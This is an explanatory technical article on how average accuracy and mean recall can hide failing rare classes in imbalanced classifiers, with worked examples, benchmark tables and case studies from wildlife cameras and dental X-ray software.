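# Average accuracy, rare-class failure and worst-case recall in imbalanced classifiers

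## Recall, class frequency and long-tailed data

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, which learn from a training set of correctly labeled examples. A dataset is imbalanced when some classes have far more training examples than others. Networks that learn from such data tend to do well on the common classes and badly on the rare ones, but the overall score can still look fine because most of the examples come from the common classes. One response is to judge a classifier by its worst class and to train it with that class in mind. This raises the technical question of whether doing so is feasible and the moral question of whether the worst-served class should come before the average. Discussing either question requires the same few terms.

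### One confusion matrix

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 bird photographs, of which 900 show sparrows, 90 show herons and 10 show bitterns. A confusion matrix counts every combination of true class and predicted class. With invented results, it might look like this:

| | Predicted sparrow | Predicted heron | Predicted bittern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sparrow | 882 | 16 | 2 | 900 |
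| True heron | 27 | 63 | 0 | 90 |
| True bittern | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 915 | 81 | 4 | 1,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. There are 882 + 63 + 2 = 947 of them, so the accuracy is 94.7%.

Recall is calculated along a row of the confusion matrix. The classifier correctly labelled 63 of the 90 heron photographs, a recall of 70%. Recall is 98% for sparrows and 20% for bitterns. Precision is calculated down a column. The classifier predicted "heron" 81 times and was right 63 times, a precision of 77.8%. It predicted "bittern" only four times and was right twice, a precision of 50%. Coverage is the column total as a share of all predictions, which is 91.5% for sparrows, 8.1% for herons and 0.4% for bitterns. Bitterns make up 1% of the photographs, so the classifier predicts them less than half as often as they occur.

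Dividing every count by 1,000 turns the table into shares. Let K be the number of classes and $C_{ij}$ the share of all examples that have true class i and predicted class j. In the notation of Rangwani, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics*, the measures are then:

- class frequency (or class prior) of class i: $\pi_i = \sum_j C_{ij}$
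- recall of class i: $r_i = C_{ii} / \sum_j C_{ij} = C_{ii}/\pi_i$
- precision of class i: $C_{ii} / \sum_k C_{ki}$
- coverage of class i: $\sum_j C_{ji}$
- accuracy: $\sum_i C_{ii} = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$
- mean recall: $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i$
- lowest recall: $\min_i r_i$

Because $C_{ii} = \pi_i r_i$, accuracy is the average of the recalls weighted by class frequency, which here is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.947. Bittern recall has a weight of 0.01. Mean recall weights the three classes equally and is 62.7%. The lowest recall is 20%, for bitterns.

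Names and layouts vary between papers. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, puts the true classes in the columns, so his matrix is the transpose of the one above. He uses "macro recall" for mean recall, "prevalence" for the number of examples in a class and "bias" for the number of predictions of that class. In standard software, mean recall is usually called balanced accuracy, and scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* is defined as the average of the recalls on each class.

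Opitz also describes mean recall as the chance that the classifier is right about a random example from a randomly chosen class. This equals the accuracy after rescaling the classes to equal size. If every heron counts ten times and every bittern ninety times, each class weighs 900, and the accuracy is (882 + 630 + 180) / 2,700, or 62.7% again.

Rescaling multiplies a whole row by the same number, so it leaves every recall unchanged, but it does change precision. The rescaled table has 182 "bittern" answers, 180 of them right, so bittern precision rises from 50% to 98.9% although the classifier has not changed. A precision figure therefore applies only to one class mix, while a recall figure carries over to another mix provided that the examples within each class stay the same in kind. Mean recall also has a fixed baseline for guessing, since a classifier that ignores its input scores 1/K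 on average, however it spreads its guesses over the K classes.

### Where long tails come from

The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class in the training set divided by the size of the smallest. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, write it as $\rho = \max_i n_i / \min_i n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of training examples in class i. The bird counts above give a ratio of 90. The ratio is a crude measure because it depends only on the sizes of two classes, and a single very small class can inflate it.

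A long-tailed dataset is imbalanced and also has a great many rare classes. From the largest class to the smallest, the sizes drop steeply and then stay low across many classes. The common classes form the head and the rare ones the tail, and each paper has to state its cut-off. Chris Anderson's business book *The Long Tail* made the phrase popular, using it for niche products whose combined sales can rival those of the bestsellers. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) keep that idea in their definition in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*: each tail class has few examples, but together the tail classes matter a great deal. Strictly speaking, a dataset with only three kinds of bird can be imbalanced but not long-tailed, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people now use the terms more or less interchangeably.

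Photographs of wild species are the standard example of long-tailed data, because some species are more abundant or easier to photograph than others. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) draws on the archive of iNaturalist, a website where naturalists post sightings and other users confirm the identification. The archive held about 54,000 classes and 1.1 million observations, and more than 19,000 of the classes had only one observation. To leave data for testing, the researchers kept only classes with sightings from at least 20 different observers, which left 5,089. The resulting training set still had an imbalance ratio of 435, compared with 1.78 for ImageNet, the standard photograph collection of the time. The full archive was even more skewed, because the filter had removed the rarest classes.

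Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, found the same long-tailed distribution in birders' photographs from around the world and in the street trees of Pasadena. It also appears in images from automatic cameras. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (2025) reports that domestic cows appear in more than half of the pictures in a North American collection covering 48 species and subspecies, while some rare or endangered species have only a handful.

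*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few common abnormalities account for most of what radiologists find on chest X-rays, while many clinically important ones are rare. Its training set has 142,928 images and 30 possible findings. Unlike in the bird example, one image can belong to several classes, because an X-ray can show several findings at once. Each finding therefore needs its own yes-or-no table. Recall is still the share of images with the finding in which the classifier detects it.

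Text categories are skewed in size largely because classification schemes mix broad headings with narrow ones. In the patent collection examined in *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026), the biggest categories are general-purpose fields such as digital data processing, while the smallest are highly specialised and have fewer than ten training examples each. The largest category has more than 1,000 times as many examples as the smallest. Job advertisements are similarly skewed. In *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024), almost a third of the 2,911 occupation codes have fewer than ten examples, and only about 250 have more than 100. Mao (2025) also reports long tails in legal benchmarks in *Exploring Selective Retrieval-Augmentation for Long-Tail Legal Text Classification*.

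Van Horn and colleagues point out that correcting the imbalance by collecting more examples of the rare classes is often impractical and sometimes impossible. The well-known balanced datasets were balanced manually. Rangwani (2024) notes in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* that this work is expensive and means discarding labelled examples of the common classes.

### How researchers build the test beds

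Researchers can't choose the class imbalance in a natural dataset, so to control it they delete training images from a balanced one. The names of the resulting datasets end in "-LT", for "long-tailed".

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32×32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each collection has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. To make long-tailed versions, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, number the classes from 0 and keep $n_i \mu^i$ training images of class i, where $n_i$ is the original class size and μ is a constant between 0 and 1, so each class is μ times the size of the one before. For CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, μ is about 0.6, and the class sizes run from 5,000, 2,997 and 1,796 down to 83 and 50. They vary μ to make versions with ratios from 10 to 200. Cao and colleagues also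 use a "step" version, in which half of the classes stay large and the other half all shrink to the same small size.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-LT in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. They drew the class sizes from a Pareto distribution, which produces a few very large values and many small ones. This left about 115,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 5 to 1,280 per class. They built Places-LT, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, in a similar way.

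iNaturalist 2018, a later edition of the species dataset with more classes but fewer training images, needed no thinning. Its 8,142 classes range from 1,000 training images down to 2, as *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) reports.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
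|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 12,406 | 5,000 and 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | equal for all classes |

The CIFAR rows show the versions with a ratio of 100. *PI-H2T* (2025) still uses four of the five datasets as benchmarks.

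CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT are long-tailed only in their training sets. The rarest class in CIFAR-100-LT has 5 training images but 100 test images, which is useful because recall measured on five test images would mean very little. The measurement is still coarse, since a single test image changes a class's recall by one percentage point on CIFAR-100-LT and two on ImageNet-LT.

Balance in the test set has another consequence. If all K classes have the same number of test images, every class frequency in the test set is 1/K, and the formula for accuracy becomes

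$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i ,$$

which is mean recall. Van Horn and Perona make this point about their own test sets, and it explains why the literature is so relaxed about the words. Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, for instance, treat "per-class recall" and "per-class accuracy" as the same thing, and what they report as mean accuracy is mean recall. On these benchmarks that does no harm. It would on a test set that keeps the natural skew, as the patent collection's does, where accuracy and mean recall can lie as far apart as the 94.7% and 62.7% of the bird example. The 2017 edition of iNaturalist falls in between, with anything from 4 to about 30 validation images per class.

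### From class scores to a training objective

A neural network does not output a class directly. For each input it computes one number per class, and these raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of all the results. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of class i is

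$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 2 for sparrow, 1 for heron and 0 for bittern. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest score. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 1 to the bittern score alone would multiply the odds of bittern against either other bird by e.

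Training needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are, usually cross-entropy. For one example with true class y, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigned to the true class. If the photograph shows a sparrow, the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. If it shows a bittern, the loss is about 2.41. The loss is zero when the network puts all its probability on the true class, and it grows without limit as the true class's probability approaches zero.

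Accuracy would be a poor guide for training because it counts each answer as either right or wrong. A slight change to the network's weights usually leaves that count the same, so it doesn't show which changes would help. Cross-entropy responds to every small shift in the probabilities. The training procedure computes this loss on a batch of examples, works out how each weight affects it, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

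What ordinary training minimises is the average of this loss over all training examples, with every example counting equally. Sorted by class, that average is

$$\sum_i \pi_i L_i ,$$

where $L_i$ is the mean loss on the examples of class i and $\pi_i$ is the class frequency in the training set. This has the same form as accuracy, with losses in place of recalls, and Rangwani and colleagues accordingly describe cross-entropy as appropriate when accuracy is the goal, but liable to perform poorly when the goal gives classes or errors other weights. In a training set with the bird counts above, sparrows would supply 900 of the 1,000 terms in the average and bitterns ten.

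## How an average hides a failing class

The bird classifier described earlier labelled 94.7% of its photographs correctly but recognised only two in ten bitterns. Another classifier could miss every bittern and still score higher. Accuracy can stay high when a rare class fails because so few of the examples belong to that class. Mean recall weights every class equally, but with hundreds of classes, the failure of any one barely lowers the mean. A short calculation for each measure shows how badly a class can fail at a given score.

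### How much failure a high accuracy permits

Accuracy, written a here, is the sum $\sum_i \pi_i r_i$. Pick one class, k, and suppose that the classifier gets every example of every other class right. Those other examples make up a share $1 - \pi_k$ of the total, so accuracy can be no higher than

$$a \le (1-\pi_k) + \pi_k r_k ,$$

which rearranges to

$$r_k \ge 1 - \frac{1-a}{\pi_k} .$$

A classifier with accuracy a gets a share 1 − a of all examples wrong. If the frequency $\pi_k$ of class k is greater than 1 − a, the class has more examples than there are errors, so the classifier must get some of the class right. If $\pi_k$ is at most 1 − a, the errors could include every example of the class, so the formula guarantees nothing and recall on the class can be zero. Several classes can have zero recall at once if their frequencies add up to at most 1 − a.

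Take the same bird frequencies as before, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a new classifier with recalls of 0.99, 0.80 and 0:

| | Class frequency | Recall | Contribution to accuracy | Recall guaranteed by the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 | at least 0.959 |
| Heron | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.072 | at least 0.589 |
| Bittern | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | none |

The new classifier's accuracy is 0.891 + 0.072 = 96.3%, 1.6 points higher than the earlier classifier's. Mean recall is (0.99 + 0.80 + 0) / 3 = 59.7%, three points lower than before, and the lowest recall has dropped from 20% to zero. In 1,000 photographs the new classifier makes 37 errors: 9 sparrows, 18 herons and all 10 bitterns, which are 1% of the photographs but 27% of the errors.

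Under this weighting, raising sparrow recall from 99% to 100% would add 0.9 points to accuracy. Bittern recall would have to rise from zero to 90% to add the same amount. Someone who compares models by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the improvement on bitterns.

The 96.3% also holds only for this class mix. At a marsh where 60% of the birds are sparrows, 30% herons and 10% bitterns, the same three recalls give an accuracy of 83.4%. The classifier is the same, but the birds it can't recognise are ten times as common there.

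A long-tailed dataset can contain thousands of rare classes that together have little effect on average accuracy. In the unfiltered iNaturalist archive, about 19,000 classes, over a third of the total, have only one observation each. Together they make up about 1.7% of all observations, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still be about 98% accurate.

*Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (2024) studies methods that compress a training set into a few synthetic images per class. It tested networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which both the training and test sets were long-tailed, with 1,000 test photographs in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. With a budget of 10 synthetic images per class, one existing method produced a network that put every photograph into the largest class. That class made up 44.7% of the test set, so the network's accuracy was 44.7%, even though its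 recall was zero for the other nine classes. The same method scored much lower with a budget of 50, which made it look as if more data had produced a worse network.

### How much failure a high mean recall permits

Mean recall would have revealed that network's failure at once, since perfect recall on one class out of ten and zero on the rest gives a mean of 10%, the score for guessing. It works even better with two classes. *Damage detection in railway wheels from impact-induced ultrasonic ring-down* (2026) uses data from 22 wheelsets, 17 defective and 5 healthy. A detector that called every wheelset defective would have an accuracy of 77% but a mean recall of 50%, again no better than guessing. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), on predicting injury severity in crashes involving automated driving systems, makes mean recall its main measure and reports accuracy only as a supplement,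 with the stated aim of stopping the most frequent class from dominating the evaluation.

Mean recall does achieve that, but it offers less and less protection to any single class as the number of classes grows. Suppose that Z of the K classes have zero recall. The other K − Z classes can have a recall of at most 1 each, so the recalls add up to at most K − Z. By definition they add up to Km, where m is the mean recall. Hence

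$$Km \le K - Z, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Z \le K(1-m) .$$

If the mean recall over K classes is m, up to K(1 − m) of them, rounded down, can have zero recall. For the three birds, the mean recall of 59.7% gives 3 × 0.403 = 1.21, so one class can have zero recall, and the bitterns do. For the network that put everything in one class out of ten, the limit is nine, which is the number of classes that failed.

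Mean recall across K classes must exceed 1 − 1/K to guarantee that no class has zero recall. With two classes the threshold is 50%, which is why the measure suits the railway wheels. It rises to 66.7% with three classes, 90% with ten and 99.9% with 1,000.

A classifier with 1,000 classes and a mean recall of 58.5%, a good score on ImageNet-LT in the early 2020s, could have zero recall on up to 1,000 × 0.415 = 415 classes if it had perfect recall on the other 585. The same mean could also come from a recall of 58.5% on every class, or from just under 58.6% on 999 classes and zero on one. The complete failure of one class in 1,000 lowers the mean by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

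Mean recall counts equal gains equally, whatever a class's starting recall. Raising one class's recall from 90% to 95% adds as much as raising another's from zero to 5%, so a method can rise in the rankings by improving only the classes that already had high recall.

Papers on long-tailed recognition usually also report mean recall separately for classes with more than 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20. This helps when the rare classes fail as a group. But Du and Wu object that the grouping is far too coarse, since high recall on the easy classes in a group can hide very low recall on others. The bound also applies within each group, so if 100 rare classes have a mean recall of 35%, as many as 65 of them could have zero recall.

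### An audit of published methods

The bounds show only what could happen. To find out what trained networks do, Du and Wu (2023) measured the recall of each class for the leading methods of the preceding years, using the balanced test sets of CIFAR-100-LT, ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. They used the trained networks that the methods' developers had released, and where there was none, they trained one with the official code and original settings. Each cell in the table gives the mean recall followed by the lowest recall, both in per cent, and a dash marks a combination that they did not report.

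| Method | Response to imbalance | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 38.74 / 0 | 43.90 / 0 | 28.71 / 0 |
| BSCE (2020) | corrects the softmax for class sizes | 42.24 / 3 | 50.48 / 0 | 37.18 / 0 |
| LDAM (2019) | demands wider margins for rare classes | 43.51 / 3 | – | – |
| LADE (2021) | separates class frequency from the rest of what the network learns | 44.39 / 5 | – | – |
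| cRT (2020) | retrains the final layer | – | 49.64 / 0 | – |
| DiVE (2021) | trains on another network's outputs | 45.11 / 2 | 53.63 / 0 | – |
| MiSLAS (2021) | trains in two stages and corrects overconfidence | 47.05 / 5 | – | 40.48 / 3 |
| RIDE (2021) | combines several classifiers | 48.64 / 2 | 55.69 / 0 | – |
| PaCo (2021) | learns by comparing images with each other | 51.24 / 5 | 58.53 / 0 | 40.45 / 0 |

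On CIFAR-100-LT, the specialised methods range from about 42% to 51% in mean recall, while their lowest recall stays between 2% and 5% and shows no upward trend. They all improve on plain cross-entropy, whose lowest recall is zero. On ImageNet-LT, every existing method that Du and Wu tested has zero recall on at least one class, including PaCo, which has the highest mean recall among them. On Places-LT, PaCo and MiSLAS differ by only 0.03 points in mean recall, but PaCo recognises no images from one of the 365 scene classes, while MiSLAS recognises at least 3% of the images in every class.

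The rows are not strictly comparable, as Du and Wu concede, because the methods came with different training settings. Du and Wu mainly wanted to see how much each method gained from their own add-on. The lowest recalls are also imprecise. On CIFAR-100-LT, the gap between 2% and 5% is three photographs, which is too few to justify ranking RIDE below PaCo.

A minimum recall of zero over 1,000 classes could mean that one class failed or that several hundred did. Du and Wu also report the harmonic mean, which allows a better estimate. It is the number of classes divided by the sum of 1/r over all classes, where r is the recall of each class. They replaced each recall of zero with 0.001, so each class at zero adds 1,000 to the sum. For PaCo on ImageNet-LT the harmonic mean is 21.79%, so the sum is 1,000 / 0.2179, or about 4,590. Given the mean recall of 58.53%, the other classes must account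 for at least 1,700 of this. At most two classes can therefore have a recall of zero, whereas the mean recall alone would allow up to 414.

The same calculation for plain cross-entropy gives between 54 and 78 classes at zero. The specialised methods therefore helped the worst-served classes considerably, but the lowest recall does not reflect this because it is zero for both. Chance may explain the last one or two classes still at zero under the specialised methods. With 50 test photographs, a class with a true recall of 5% has about an 8% chance of scoring zero. A recall of 5% is dreadful too, but this is a reason not to read much into the difference between zero and 2% on this benchmark.

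Du and Wu left out iNaturalist 2018 because its test split has only three images per class. If all 8,142 classes had a true recall of 70%, about 220 would still score zero by chance.

The networks in this audit are about five years old, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) still found worst-class accuracy far below overall accuracy when they tested existing methods on ImageNet-LT in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*.

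### Horses, turkeys and other field cases

The failures can be bigger on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, which are long-tailed without any thinning. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* describes a network trained on the North American collection, which is dominated by domestic cows. The researchers capped every class at 100,000 images, leaving about 816,000 in total, and set aside a random tenth for testing. Their best network was 99.40% accurate on that tenth and 99.22% accurate on the tail classes alone.

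Those scores flatter the network. The cameras shoot in bursts, so a random split can put nearly identical frames of the same animal into both the training set and the test set. The researchers therefore built a second test set from a separate camera collection, using the nine species that the two collections share. All nine are tail classes in the training data. Accuracy fell to 52.55%, with these results by species:

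| Species | Test images | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 344 | 87.79% |
| American black bear | 475 | 77.05% |
| Virginia opossum | 725 | 65.79% |
| Bobcat | 333 | 61.26% |
| Red fox | 413 | 54.72% |
| Eastern gray squirrel | 312 | 45.51% |
| Striped skunk | 297 | 21.55% |
| Wild turkey | 427 | 0% |
| Horse | 63 | 0% |

The mean of the nine recalls is 46.0%. A reader could not tell from either that figure or the accuracy that the network had missed all 490 pictures of two species. The 63 horses are less than 2% of the test set, so recognising every one of them would have raised accuracy only from 52.6% to 54.4%. Across the nine training set-ups that the researchers compared, accuracy on this test set ranged from 37.62% to 52.55%, but recall on some species was low or zero in all of them.

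In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, an extended version of the same work, Liu and Burghardt (2026) report how the network labelled the animals it misclassified. It labelled 28 of the 63 horses as domestic cows and 19 as red deer, both more common in the training data. It labelled 193 of the 427 turkeys as "unidentified bird", a separate class in the collection, and 113 as wild boar. A recall of zero counts the two turkey errors equally, though "unidentified bird" could still be useful to a biologist.

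Rarity in training can't be the whole explanation, because coyotes and black bears are tail classes too and the network recognised most of them. The new pictures also differed from the training ones. Many of the training images of horses were blurred or showed only part of the animal, while the new ones included night scenes and unusual poses. Horses and turkeys had already been among the weakest classes on the original test split, but with accuracy at 99% they were easy to overlook.

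The 2026 version adds a test on a camera collection from Missouri. This time the class that failed was a common one, wild boar, which is one of the five head classes in the training data. The configuration that did best on the original split recognised 0.05% of the boar in the Missouri pictures and misclassified most of them as red deer. An evaluation that checked only the tail classes would have missed this failure.

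The same pattern appears in network data as well as photographs. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tests methods that classify the items in a network by their connections or contents. In two of its datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, the items are research papers linked by citations, and the task is to assign each paper to a field. At an imbalance ratio of only 10, methods that used the links alone had close to zero recall on the small classes but much higher recall on the large ones.

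Accuracy can also hide missed findings in medical software, because most of what the software examines is healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging*, a pilot study of dental software, compared the software's findings on panoramic X-rays with those of experts. At each of 429 locations, the software in effect decided whether there was anything to report. It was right at 353 of them, an accuracy of 82%, but the experts had found nothing at 236 of those 353. Its recall on the locations with a finding was 73%.

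That 73% is an average over very different kinds of finding. The software detected 94% of missing teeth, 59% of cavities and crown defects, and 25% of the findings grouped as "other pathology". Everything it flagged as other pathology was correct, so its precision in that category was perfect, but a dentist who checked only the software's positive findings would not have seen the three-quarters it missed.

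## Why rare classes are missed

Three things can make a classifier miss a rare class. A classifier that maximises accuracy needs stronger evidence to predict a rare class than a common one. A network that learns a class from five photographs may recognise those five and few others. And some classes are hard to distinguish from similar classes however many examples there are. These causes often act together, but each needs a different remedy. Changing the decision rule is easy, but it can't help a network that has only memorised its five photographs, and more photographs won't separate two classes that look the same.

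### The rule that maximises accuracy

Imagine a classifier with perfect knowledge. For every class y it has the class frequency $\pi_y$ and, for every input x, the probability $p(x\mid y)$ that an example of class y looks like x. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that x belongs to class y:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_y\,p(x\mid y)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p(x\mid j)} .$$

If the classifier assigns x to class y, this is also the probability that it is right. Accuracy is the average of that probability over all inputs, so the most accurate classifier takes each input separately and picks the class with the highest $p(y\mid x)$. The denominator is the same for every class, which leaves the rule

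$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_y \; \pi_y\,p(x\mid y).$$

The Bayes classifier, which *BAPE* (2025) defines as the one with the lowest probability of misclassification, multiplies an input's likelihood under each class by that class's frequency. If one class is 99 times rarer than another, the classifier predicts the rare class only when the input is more than 99 times as likely under that class as under the common one.

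An example with a single score per item shows how much this can cost. Suppose that 99% of items belong to a head class, whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% belong to a tail class, whose scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier predicts the tail class whenever the score exceeds a threshold t. Its accuracy is

$$a(t)=0.99\,\Phi(t)+0.01\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{t-2}{2}\right)\right],$$

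where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Raising t gains some head items and loses some tail items, and accuracy peaks where the two balance:

$$0.99\,\varphi(t)=0.01\cdot\tfrac12\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{t-2}{2}\right),$$

with φ for the standard normal density. Taking logarithms turns this into $3t^2+4t-4=8\ln 198$, and the positive solution is t ≈ 3.32. (The negative solution, −4.65, exists because tail scores spread more widely in both directions. Predicting the tail class below it as well would add only 0.04 points to tail recall.)

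Out of 10,000 items, 9,900 belong to the head class and 100 to the tail class. The classifier gets all but about five of the head items right, a recall of 99.95%, but finds only about 25 of the tail items. Its accuracy is 99.2%, barely above the 99.0% it would score by always predicting the head class.

A score of 3 is 40 times as likely for an item in the tail class as for one in the head class, but the head class is 99 times as common, so an item with that score has only a 29% chance of belonging to the tail. Predicting "head" is therefore the best choice if all errors count equally. More training data would not change this result, because the classifier already has the exact score distribution of each class. It assigns 0.3% of items to the tail class, which makes up 1% of them.

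Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy move towards the same rule, because the average loss is lowest when the output probabilities equal $p(y\mid x)$. Each class score then contains a term $\log \pi_y$. On ImageNet-LT, which has an imbalance ratio of 256, this term lowers the smallest class's score by log 256, or about 5.5 points, relative to the largest, whatever the image shows. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes the standard correction, subtracting $\log \pi_y$ from each score. The classifier then compares only $p(x\mid y)$, which is the best rule for mean recall because mean recall is the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were equally frequent. The correction is the simplest form of logit adjustment, a family of methods that shift each class score by a fixed amount.

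### Learning from a handful of examples

The true $p(x\mid y)$ for photographs is unknown, so a network has to estimate it, and the smallest classes in the standard benchmarks have five training images or fewer. Zhu and colleagues compared the lowest per-class recall on training and test images for eight existing long-tailed methods, all using the same network design. On ImageNet-LT, the lowest recall ranged from 84.6% to 93.7% on training images and from 0% to 10% on test images. On CIFAR-100-LT, it ranged from 80.0% to 91.2% on training images and from 0% to 8% on test images.

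The lowest training recall in each of these pairs is a lower bound for every class, even if the class with the lowest test recall is a different one. With LOS, a 2025 method and the most accurate of the eight on ImageNet-LT, every class has a training recall of at least 93.7%. Recall for a class with five training images must be a multiple of 20%, so the network must classify all five correctly. Yet on test images, the classes with fewer than 20 training images have a mean recall of 32.7%, against 70.8% for those with more than 100. The decision rule can't be the whole explanation, since the network predicts the rare classes correctly on training images but often misses them on new ones. Zhu and colleagues' regulariser is meant to narrow this gap between training and test recall.

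Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* that classifiers miss rare classes because they learn to rely on the background. The few photographs of a rare class often share a setting. When they do, the background predicts the label as well as the object does and is easier to learn. The researchers examined this with class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a class's score. The map for a tench, a fish from a common ("head") class, covers the fish, while the map for a speedboat, from a rare ("tail") class, shifts onto the water.

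They then trained one network on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 and another on CIFAR-100-LT, and compared the two networks' maps for the same images. The maps agreed closely for head classes and much less for tail classes. Agreement with the balanced network is only a proxy for relying on the object itself, but since the images were the same, the difference must come from the training data. The camera-trap horses mentioned earlier are consistent with the same explanation, since the new pictures looked different from the training ones.

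An equation in Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, separates this problem from the effect of class frequency. The layers of a network before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes the class scores from them. Write f for the features of an image. Then, up to a constant that is the same for all classes,

$$\log p_{\text{train}}(y\mid f)=\log p_{\text{test}}(y\mid f)+\log \pi_y+\log \zeta_y(f),\qquad \zeta_y(f)=\frac{p_{\text{train}}(f\mid y)}{p_{\text{test}}(f\mid y)},$$

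where the test set has equal class frequencies. Logit adjustment removes $\log\pi_y$ and assumes that the last term is zero, meaning that training and test images of a class have the same distribution of features. When a network has memorised a rare class, the training images form a tight cluster and many test images fall outside it. For those images $\zeta_y$ is below 1, and the class loses score on top of what its frequency costs. Correcting for this would require the true distribution of the class's features, and as Shi and colleagues point out, a few examples are not enough to estimate it.

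### Classes that are hard at any size

Rarity is not the only reason classes are missed, because recall can vary widely even when classes are roughly equal in size. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Classes Are Not Equal*, using the full ImageNet, where classes have roughly equal numbers of training images. Their ResNet-50, a common network design, recognised every ostrich in the test set but only 16% of the images labelled "screen". Mean recall was 93.1% for the easiest third of the classes and 59.4% for the hardest, a gap of about 34 points. Sorting classes by their measured recall exaggerates the gap, but if all 1,000 classes were equally easy, chance would produce a gap of only about 13 points with 50 test images per class.

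The pattern holds across networks. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports recall on balanced CIFAR-10 for seven variants of a network trained with the unconventional Forward-Forward procedure. Cats have the lowest recall in all seven, from 74.5% to 80.2%, mostly because they are confused with dogs, while recall for ships, trucks and automobiles stays above 94%.

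Cui and colleagues traced the gaps between classes to the features rather than to the last layer. In networks trained on long-tailed data, the last layer has larger weights for common classes, which favours them, and retraining that layer on balanced batches evens out the weights. On balanced ImageNet the weights are already even. The large gaps remained when Cui and colleagues bypassed the last layer by giving each test image the most frequent label among its 20 nearest training images in feature space. They also remained when the last layer was fixed in advance so that all classes had equal weights and equal spacing.

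Hard classes have more varied features, and the supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* shows why with examples. Photographs of ostriches look much alike, as do photographs of macaws, but "velvet" covers bags and clothes for people and pets, any of which could also belong to another class. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) describes other research linking recall to the geometry of each class's features, including the volume they occupy and how sharply they curve. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (Kaushik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) links recall to how the variation in those features is distributed over different directions.

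The labels cause part of the difficulty. ImageNet allows one label per image, even when a keyboard and a monitor appear together. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the lowest recall rose from 16% to 45% on a relabelled test set that accepts several correct answers. Many of the predictions originally counted as errors were correct, so no change to the network could have recovered those points.

In *Beyond Static Costs*, Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026) tried to measure difficulty on long-tailed data directly, using the entropy of the network's output probabilities, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. They averaged the entropy over each class's training images part-way through training and compared it with the final test recall of the ten classes in CIFAR-10-LT, at an imbalance ratio of 50.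 The rank correlation was −0.94, so classes with more uncertain predictions almost always had lower recall.

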